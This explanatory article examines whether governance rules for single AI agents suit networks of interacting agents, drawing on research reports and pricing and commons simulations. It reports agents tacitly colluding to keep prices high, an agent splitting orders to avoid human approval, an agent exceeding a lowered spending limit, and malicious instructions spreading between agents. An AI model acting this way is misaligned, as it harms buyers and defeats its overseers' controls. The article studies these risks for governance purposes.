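# Do Rules Written for Single AI Systems Work for Networks of AI Agents?

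## What do rules for a single AI system assume?

The governance of multi-agent AI systems is the body of laws, standards and working practices that apply when two or more AI agents affect one another. The field is young, and most of its material comes from older rules written for a single AI system that one company develops and tests before release and a person oversees in use. The European Union's AI Act and most company safety policies follow this pattern. But AI agents now take on tasks that bring them into contact with other agents, some of which belong to strangers. Whether the older rules still work when agents interact depends on what those rules assume.

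### Terms and a running example

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. This loop distinguishes it from a chatbot that answers once and stops. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for the Australian government. The study defines a multi-agent system as one where more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two agents that never exchange messages meet this definition if both can edit the same file. Two running copies of the same agent also count as two agents, because each has its own working context.

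Suppose that a company needs forty laptops and gives the job to a purchasing agent with a spending limit. The purchasing agent hires a search agent, which another firm runs, to find offers. It then bargains over price and delivery with an agent that acts for a seller. ("Hires" and "bargains" describe what the software does and imply nothing about a state of mind.)

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The company is the purchasing agent's principal, and the seller is the principal of the seller's agent. The search agent's principal is harder to identify, because one firm runs the agent while it works on another firm's task. EU law adds two roles. The provider develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. If a software vendor sold the purchasing agent to the company, the vendor is the provider and the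 company is the deployer. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. The purchasing agent orchestrates the search agent but not the seller's agent, which takes no instructions from it.

Two technical standards make such contacts easier. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and use outside tools and data sources, such as a price database. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google announced in 2025, gives agents a standard way to advertise what they can do, so another firm's agent can send them a task and receive the result without access to their inner workings.

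Rules can also be applied through a protocol of this kind. A diagram in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) shows three places where rules can be applied: a component inside the agent's own system, such as a monitor for malicious instructions; the user interface, where a person can interrupt the agent; and the protocol through which two agents communicate, which is the only one of the three that lies between the agents.

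### OpenAI's practices of 2023

In December 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an early statement of single-agent rules. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices:

1. Evaluate whether the agent suits the task, in conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
2. Limit the actions it can take, and require a person's approval for decisions too important to delegate.
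3. Give it cautious defaults, such as the assumption that users would rather not spend money, and have it ask when their wishes are unclear.
4. Keep its activity legible by showing the user its reasoning and a ledger of its actions.
5. Set a second AI system to monitor it, because people cannot read every log.
6. Make its actions attributable, for instance through a unique identifier that leads back to the user.
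7. Make sure that people can interrupt it and shut it down.

The white paper is not binding. It was meant to help society agree on a baseline of good practice, so that after an accident people could see which party had fallen short. It divides the work among a model developer, a system deployer and a user. The "system deployer" builds and operates the product on top of the model. In EU terms, that party would usually be a provider, and a company that uses the product would be the deployer.

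Shavit and colleagues did consider how agents interact. They listed encounters between agents among the events that testers find hard to anticipate. They wanted users to see what their agent receives from other agents, partly so that users could notice a hostile agent trying to manipulate it. They left open whether agents should have to communicate with each other in natural language. They suggested that a third party could demand an agent's identifier before starting high-stakes dealings with it. They also proposed that a user who shuts down an agent should be able to shut down every sub-agent it has started.

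They also described correlated failure, where many agents fail together because they share a model or training data. Their example is a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases. If a shared fault disables every copy at once, the staff cannot handle all the cases and lending stops. They wrote that agents could make this worse because agents shape each other's information and can pass failures on directly. But they listed the problem under "indirect impacts" and said that a full answer would need industry-wide or society-wide measures beyond their proposals. Each of the seven practices is still a duty that someone has for a single agent.

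### Five assumptions

The practices in Shavit and colleagues' paper depend on at least five assumptions, which the paper does not list. They assume that the system has a boundary, that one party is responsible for it, that tests before release predict its behaviour, that a human can follow and stop it, and that an incident can be traced to it. All five are roughly true of an agent that books meetings in one office, but each becomes less accurate once the purchasing agent starts work.

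A company can limit an agent's actions only if it knows what the agent can reach. The purchasing agent chooses its search agent during the task, perhaps from a public directory, so whoever approved it beforehand could not have examined the whole system. AI may also have written some of what the directory lists. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. In early 2025, 6% of these servers showed signs of AI authorship, and a year later 62% did. The system can also grow without any decision by the company. If a salesperson at the seller hands the negotiation to an agent, the company's system then includes an agent that the company does not control and may not have noticed.

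Even with a single agent, more than one party may be responsible for a harm. In a hypothetical case from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained the model better, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchases, and the airline could have insisted on human consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues proposed that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. In their case, though, everyone except the airline developed, deployed or used the same agent. The laptop purchase involves three agents, each with a developer, a deployer and a user, which makes nine roles. One firm may fill several of them, and a single developer's model may run all three agents.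 A rule that identifies the responsible party for each agent doesn't determine how those parties should share a loss to which all three agents contributed.

Testing was already difficult for one agent because small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommended testing the whole task under realistic conditions. For the purchasing agent, those conditions include the seller's agent, which the company cannot bring into its own tests. It can test against simulated sellers, but Reid and colleagues point out that the results then depend heavily on the company's guesses about how real sellers configure their agents. Agents also adapt to each other, so a test that was accurate in March may no longer be accurate in June. Even a perfect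 test of each agent would miss emergent failures, which are harms that arise from interaction between agents and that nobody can locate in any one of them.

Human control weakens in two ways. First, people have more to review and less time to do it. A person who must approve many decisions gives each one less thought, as Shavit and colleagues observed of single agents, and every added agent brings more messages to read. Second, the company can switch off only some of the agents. It can switch off its purchasing agent and any sub-agents that agent started, but not the search agent, which another firm started and may be running for other customers. It also has no right to control the seller's agent.

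Reid and colleagues give an invented case close to this one. A buyer authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access-management system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager might cancel the transaction. Here the seller already has a commitment, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. The single-agent rule was still worth following, because a better-designed agent would have checked its authority again before committing and avoided the error. But the rule gave the buyer no way to undo the error.

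Failures are also harder to trace when several agents are involved. Reid and colleagues regard tracing them as straightforward record-keeping for a single agent. But suppose the company pays a fifth too much for its laptops. The search agent returned an old price, the purchasing agent accepted it without checking, and the seller's agent opened its bidding at that figure. Three firms hold the relevant records, and none has to show its logs to the others unless a contract or a law requires it. With an agent identifier, a verifiable label that ties an agent to a responsible party, the company could learn whose agent it had dealt with, but not which of the three steps caused the loss, or whether any one of them did.

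Some rules carry over to AI agents better than others. Reid and colleagues note that human organisations have long managed imperfect staff and suppliers by limiting permissions, separating the power to propose from the power to approve, keeping audit trails and checking counterparties. These practices extend to agents fairly well. Reid and colleagues expect more trouble where a rule depends on people working at human speed, on staff not all making the same mistake, or on deterrents such as dismissal, which do not deter software.

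### Three settings, and who can act in each

How much these assumptions fail depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings, or tiers, by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Setting | Who makes the rules | Who can act | The purchasing agent's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | That organisation, across the whole system | The company runs both the purchasing agent and the search agent, and no outside agent takes part |
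| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that sets the terms | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties to the agreement, or the platform, for what passes between them | The agents meet in a marketplace whose terms both firms have accepted |
| Open environment | No common authority; at most, voluntary standards | Each organisation for its own agents; beyond that, only collective action | The purchasing agent finds a seller's agent on the open web, and nobody vouches for it |

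The same software can appear in all three rows. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the study, the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share, not on their architecture, task or scale. Under singular governance, the five assumptions hold reasonably well, or the company can make them hold. It can log every message, test the agents together and shut them all down. If a vendor runs an agent on the company's behalf, Reid and colleagues treat the two firms as jointly deploying one agent, so outsourcing alone does not move a system into another setting.

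Federated governance replaces some of that control with an agreement and shared infrastructure. The agreement can require participants to test their agents jointly and report incidents. The infrastructure can include common identifiers, tamper-evident logs and a delay before a transaction becomes final, which would have helped the buyer of the server hardware. These measures assume that participants follow the agreement. Reid and colleagues exclude cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, such as a seller who signs the marketplace's terms and then cheats.

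A company that deploys an agent in an open environment has two main options. It can give the agent narrow goals and few tools, and treat every counterparty as a possible adversary. Or it can let a more capable agent deal with others that have adopted the same voluntary standards, which requires a way to verify that they have. Reid and colleagues consider the registries and reputation systems needed for this largely immature.

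### How common the problem was in mid-2026

Most of these arrangements were still in the future when the study appeared in August 2026. Reid and colleagues found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design. The researchers had not yet seen any organisation deliberately join agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. When customer-facing products combined agents, one agent typically passed a query to another with its full context, and often only one was active at a time. The main exception was coding tools, which already started worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

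The finding comes from the authors' consultations with selected people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, rather than from a survey. The authors thank ten people by name for advice on industry practice. They don't count deployments, and they call the result a snapshot of a fast-moving market. The consultations are reasonable evidence that planned networks of agents were uncommon among established firms of this kind, but weak evidence about anyone else.

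It also gives little information about unplanned contact. Office agents that work for different employees can already meet through a shared calendar, document or codebase. Members of the public use personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, without approval from a compliance department, and some of these agents have begun using services designed for human customers. Commercial bargaining was about halfway to the running example, because Pactum's agents were negotiating for Walmart within preset limits, but the suppliers were still represented by humans.

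## Why can a group of safe agents be unsafe?

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each of its members is safe. If so, testing each agent and admitting only those that pass would not be enough to make a network safe. This earlier Gradient Institute report considers only agents that a single organisation controls, which is the easiest case. Even in that case, it argues, a company that has analysed every agent separately still has to analyse the system as a whole.

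### What composes and what does not

Some properties carry over from the members to the group. If ten agents can each spend at most $1,000, together they can spend at most $10,000. If no agent can delete a file, the group can't either.

Confidentiality does not carry over from individual agents to a group. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send email, while another can send email but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if the first agent can pass text to the second, together they can leak all the records.

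Other harms come from a mismatch between agents rather than a fault in any one of them. Cars that keep left and cars that keep right are each safe on roads where everyone does the same, but they can collide if they share a road. Inspecting either car alone would not reveal the problem.

Reid and colleagues give an invented example with the same structure. After a power cut, an agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands of people switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again. Each agent used the word as its own field does, so testing either agent there could have missed the problem.

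These examples show that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own, but experiments and incident reports are needed to estimate how often this happens.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies such failures in the most detail. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and sorts the rest by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

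Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Two self-driving cars may both try to let an ambulance through but block the road because one pulls left and the other pulls right.

Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. This is broader than the everyday meaning of the word. For example, a personal assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. If many assistants do this, restaurants turn diners away and then have empty tables.

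Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete, such as sellers' agents that keep prices high at the buyers' expense.

Researchers call an agent "aligned" if it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. The restaurant assistants are aligned because each does what its user wants. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that alignment is not enough for safety when several agents interact, even if the agents have very similar goals.

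They also describe seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another does not | A seller's agent cannot prove that a used car is sound, so the buyer's agent refuses a fair price |
| Network effects | A small change to an agent or a connection alters the whole group's behaviour | A developer updates a model and accidentally disconnects a large number of applications that rely on it |
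| Selection pressures | Training methods and users' choices favour harmful traits | Users keep the negotiating agents that beat their rivals, and the winners turn out to be the deceptive ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | In 2011 two simple pricing bots reacted to each other until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Victims of ransomware are more likely to pay an attacker whose software is certain to restore their data |
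| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals together produce a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the number, variety or connections of agents | An attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking steps to a capable model and the harmful steps to a weaker one with fewer safeguards |

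The risk factors overlap. For example, private information might start a conflict that a feedback loop then makes worse. The evidence for them is also uneven. Hammond and colleagues offer a case study for every risk factor except emergent agency, and they call their discussion of it "necessarily quite speculative".

### Errors that accumulate, coincide and spread

Small errors compound along a chain of agents just as they do over the many steps of one agent's task. If a task passes through 20 agents, each with an independent 99% chance of getting its step right, the whole task has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of success. Every agent would meet a rule requiring 99% reliability, even though the chain as a whole would not. For the chain to reach 99%, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. The developer of a single agent can observe the success rate of the whole task, but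 when the steps belong to different firms, each firm may see only how often its own step succeeds.

This calculation treats every error as equally bad, but later agents can make an error worse. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent moves workers from other products, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. These three agents did their jobs properly with the number they received. Reid and colleagues argue that agents built on language models typically accept such a number, whereas a human colleague might question it.

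Agents can also fail at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the faults are independent, about 10 agents fail on a typical day. If instead all the agents run on the same model and the fault lies in that model, all 1,000 fail together on 1% of days, or three to four days a year, and none fail on the other days. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases, and a test of a single agent would find the same 1% failure rate. But a repair team sized for the average, like the staff behind the loan-approval chatbot, could not cope with 1,000 failures at once.

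Backup agents also add less protection when they share the same faults. Reid and colleagues imagine a bank's fraud-detection system with five agents, all variants of one model. Suppose each agent misses a tenth of frauds. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 cases. If they have the same blind spot, all five miss one fraud in ten, and their agreement makes the transaction look legitimate. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse". Using models from different developers reduces the problem but may not remove it, because many models share training data and basic design.

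However, shared faults can make some systems more reliable. If the agents in the 20-step chain could only fail together, the chain would succeed 99% of the time instead of 82%. The correlation that undermines a set of backups can therefore help a chain, so an agent's fault rate alone is not enough to judge whether the system is safe.

Finally, errors can spread. Suppose each error triggers R further errors on average. A single initial error then produces an expected total of 1 + R + R² + R³ + … errors, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. The total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite. A real cascade would still end, either by chance, because it ran out of agents, or because someone stopped it.

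In a simple network, R is the number of agents that use each output multiplied by the chance that each of them turns a wrong input into a wrong output. If three agents use each output and each passes on an error 30% of the time, R is 0.9. If a fourth agent with the same rate starts using each output, R rises to 1.2, and the expected total number of errors goes from 10 to infinity. Each agent is as reliable as before, so a test of one agent would give the same result before and after the change. Hammond and colleagues cite experiments in which malicious instructions spread from agent to agent in a similar way.

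### High prices without messages

Agents can collude without anyone making an error. Suppose two sellers' agents set the price of the same laptop each day. Each earns 10 if both set a high price and 5 if both set a low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 12 that day and the other earns less than 5. An agent that expected to sell for only one day would undercut, to earn 12 instead of 10.

The calculation changes when the agents meet every day. Each can keep its price high until the other undercuts, then keep it low forever. An agent that undercuts gains 2 today and loses 5 on every later day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow.

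An agent that keeps its price high earns 10 every day, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that undercuts earns 12 today and 5 a day from tomorrow, which is worth 12 + 5δ/(1 − δ). High prices last if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 12 − 7δ, so δ must be at least 2/7, or about 0.29. A firm that values tomorrow's profit nearly as much as today's has a δ close to 1, far above this threshold.

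The agents never exchange a message. Each only needs to see the other's price, which is usually public. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, where the parties communicate. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for AI agents, because their communication can look very different from human communication.

The calculation shows that high prices can last, not that agents will reach them. Permanent low prices are equally stable, and a pair of agents could settle on them instead. But software that learns from its profits may find the high-price pattern because it is profitable, even if no developer intended it. A developer who tested one of these agents alone would see only a program that responds to a rival's price, as ordinary competitors do.

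### New failures and amplified ones

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report distinguishes failures that only a group can have from those that already exist in single agents and become more or less common when agents interact. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the problem would disappear if each agent were better when judged alone.

Making each agent more reliable would largely fix the 20-step chain. If each agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the chain's success rate would rise from 82% to 98%. Conformity bias, another of the six failure modes in the 2025 report, is also an amplified failure. Language models tend to agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. When agents agree with each other this way, a weak claim can gain support at every exchange until the whole group endorses it, even though no agent was very confident in it at the start.

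Better agents would not solve the problem with the two sellers, because an agent that was better at earning profit might find the high-price pattern sooner. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. Progress in single-agent safety and capability is therefore a reason for optimism about only some group failures.

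Some failures fall between the two types, such as those in a monoculture, where each agent already has the same fault but simultaneous failure requires a group.

Interaction can also make a system safer. Suppose three agents vote on an answer and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that voting can correct individual errors, and Hammond and colleagues say that their own report almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems. So neither report shows that groups of agents are less safe overall than single agents.

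### Are agents with one operator simply one system?

Single-agent rules can cover agents with one operator if the agents are treated as parts of a single system. The operator can test them together and require 99% reliability from the whole chain. This works only if the rule, and the people who apply it, treat the group as the thing to be tested. Reading the rules this way means accepting the argument about composition, because it replaces a test of each agent with a test of the group.

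Agents with the same owner can also have conflicting goals. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with an inventory agent, which tries to keep products in stock, and a cash-flow agent, which tries to keep money out of unsold goods. The inventory agent orders more, so the cash-flow agent delays the orders. The inventory agent marks them all as critical, and the cash-flow agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000. The inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and suffers both shortages and surpluses, even though each agent meets its own target. Human approval for large purchases is a standard safeguard for single agents, but it fails here because the agents are working against each other.

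Testing the whole group also becomes harder as it grows. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. A new version of one agent's model can change how the others behave, so the company has to test the group again after each update.

Under federated governance or in an open environment the reply fails altogether, because no operator controls every agent.

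### Can a rule for each agent require care towards others?

A more promising reply is that a single-agent rule could cover interaction. It could require every provider to build agents that check surprising inputs, ask about ambiguous messages and confirm a counterparty's authority. In the cascade with three users of each output, if better checks halved the chance of passing on an error from 30% to 15%, R would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total would fall from 10 errors to fewer than 2. Checking the 105,000-unit forecast against the previous year's sales would probably have prevented the supply-chain failure.

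*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a similar conclusion about rules that apply to AI models. It argues that widespread use of AI can create a "collective capability" that nobody can predict by studying one model, and it lists monocultures and cascading failures among the risks. It proposes to complement rules for models rather than replace them, because such rules still help control certain dangerous capabilities. Its discussion of collective effects is short and mostly about the future, so it supports the logic of the argument more than any estimate of how large the effects are.

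A duty of care is difficult to set because the right amount of care depends on facts outside the agent. To keep R below 1, an agent must pass on fewer than a third of errors if three agents use each output, and fewer than a quarter if four do. A provider that does not know how many agents will use its output cannot tell which standard to meet. A regulator could set one strict limit for everyone, such as 5%, which would keep R below 1 with up to 19 users of each output. But this would burden an agent with one user as much as an agent with 19.

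Firms also have too little incentive to add checks, because the firm that adds one pays for it while much of the benefit goes to firms further along the chain. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little about such risks unless they use common protocols. A legal duty would help because it would also bind competitors.

Individual care is not enough to prevent some failures, though. A careful driver could keep to the left or the right, and only a common convention can settle which. A careful provider chooses the most reliable model, but if every provider does so, they create a monoculture. A rule that forbade an agent to respond to a rival's price would remove the threat that keeps both sellers' prices high, but it would also forbid the agent to cut its price when the rival does.

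## What has been observed when AI agents interact?

Most of the evidence about interacting AI agents comes from simulations, where researchers control every agent and can repeat the same situation many times. Pricing is the best-studied case, because economists can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices in advance and compare them with the prices the agents settle on.

### Language models as sellers

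Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market with two sellers and gave each seller a language model to set its prices. Each unit costs a seller 1. If each seller chose its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92.

In every round, an agent sees the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It then sets a price. The agents cannot exchange messages. Their instructions tell them to maximise long-run profit, but don't suggest that they cooperate or retaliate, and don't reveal that the competitor is also software.

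The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each of two prompts. One prompt told the agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other reminded them that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the reminder and were higher with the profitability prompt, which also brought profits close to a monopolist's.

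In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt about profitability, and found the same problem to a lesser degree. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79. Each seller earned 27.2 per round on average, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 under a monopoly, so the agents captured about 43% of the extra profit a monopolist could have earned.

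The agents' notes partly explain this behaviour. Some agents wrote notes warning against starting a price war, so Fish and colleagues tested whether these warnings affected prices. They reset a run to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the sentence. Agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did. This reaction faded over several rounds, so it was milder than the permanent price cut in the earlier two-seller calculation.

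That calculation also implies that impatient sellers should compete. Fish and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 agents impatient by telling them that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost exactly the same as without the instruction. The agents mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often, perhaps because mentioning the future, even to downplay it, drew their attention to it.

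### What raises or lowers the price

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, got a different result when they set each agent's planning horizon more directly. They told agents running on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, to maximise profit over either a long or a short period. The agents with a short horizon priced competitively. The researchers also varied the number of sellers, the data each seller could see and the size of the model.

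| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with short horizons | About 0% |
| Two with long horizons | 22% |
| One with a long horizon, one with a short horizon | 10% |
| Two, one of which sees less market data | 7% |
| Two, one using a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three with long horizons | 36% |
| Four with long horizons | 11% |
| Five with long horizons | 3% |

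Most of these results fit ordinary economic theory, which predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers have different aims, cannot see each other's prices or face many competitors. Adding a third seller to a market of two did not fit this prediction, although three sellers took longer to settle. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports a similar pattern in simulated auctions, where language models colluded when there were few bidders and competed as the number grew.

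Competing firms may buy their agents from different vendors. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, therefore tested 11 combinations of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. High prices should be hard to sustain in such a market because a seller can profit by undercutting the others. If three sellers hold the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth drops its price to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while the other sellers' profits fall to 0.08 each.

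Lee measured collusion as the share of the extra monopoly profit that the sellers captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ measures the share of a monopoly's extra profit that sellers capture, from 0 in a competitive market to 1 under a monopoly. It reached 0.79 when all four sellers used Claude, 0.72 with Gemini and 0.24 with DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none of the extra profit, but customers did not benefit, because the agents raised their prices past the monopoly level, lost buyers and never settled.

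On average, markets that mixed models from different vendors were about as collusive as markets with one model. Only markets with one agent from each vendor were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini made collusion worse, because Gemini agents opened with the highest prices and others followed. Gemini agents earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below them.

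Lee used each vendor's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models. Mixing vendors also had little effect in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) that Lee describes. Pairs of agents from different providers colluded about as much as pairs that shared a model. Instructing the agents not to collude made no difference, but external enforcement reduced collusion. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that agents using GPT-5-mini did respond to such an instruction. A ban written into the prompt may therefore work only for some agents.

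The way a firm connects a model to its market also affects prices. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), the cheapest seller wins every customer, which normally pushes prices down towards cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price each round still kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of past results and updated a range of possible prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the model and its prompt is not enough, because the same model can behave differently in another deployment.

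### Older pricing software and German petrol stations

Economists knew before language models that pricing software could learn to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of how much profit it will eventually earn if it charges price a in situation s. After each round it replaces the estimate for the price it has just tried with

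(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest estimate in that situation. The learning rate α sets how much weight the program gives to new experience, and δ is the discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs typically settled well above the competitive price and somewhat below the monopoly price. When one undercut the other, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which would take centuries at one price change a day. Fish and colleagues' language models needed fewer than 300 rounds.

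Other learning programs gave different results. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found high prices only when two copies of an algorithm called UCB faced each other. Bichler and colleagues tested 21 pairings of learning programs without UCB, and 20 of them ended at competitive prices after ten million rounds. Mixing old and new software can also weaken collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program that was still learning, prices were only 8% above the competitive level.

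The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not announce when they install it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe four measures in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations had several such changes close together.

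Stations that adopted may already have differed from the others. To reduce this bias, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. They estimated that adoption raised profit margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did.

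This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition but does not prove that the programs colluded. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption rather than observing it, and could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

### Shared resources

A group can also harm itself by using up something that all its members need. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents that run on the same model and each privately decide how much to take every month. The resource then partly regrows.

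*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a later variant in which the agents cannot talk to each other. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and the fish left after each round double, up to that limit. If five agents take 10 units each per round, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can catch 600 units over 12 rounds. If they take 12 each, the stock falls to 80 at the start of the second round and 40 at the start of the third. They then take the last 40 and empty the lake, having caught 160 units in total.

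Most groups in the original GovSim failed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their resource use. It also cites a 2025 study in which agents managed a common resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger commercial models also did better.

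Better models may therefore remove part of the problem, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites newer experiments with other games in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. An agent that can work out the sustainable catch still has to decide whether to keep to it when others might not.

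In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and made their own rules, which they discussed, wrote as short computer programs and voted on. A rule could fine an agent for taking too much, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the hardest version, the fishery could not support all five. The agents readily proposed rules that would save the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. Most people would probably want an individual agent to hesitate before removing another, but here that hesitation left the whole group at risk.

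### Conventions

Agents can also solve a shared problem without anyone in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested groups of 24 agents in a naming game (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each round, two randomly selected agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but had no information that it belonged to a larger group.

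The experiments used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the whole group eventually settled on one letter, and groups of up to 200 agents did too. Agreeing on a letter is the same kind of problem as choosing which side of the road to drive on, and the agents solved it by interacting only in pairs.

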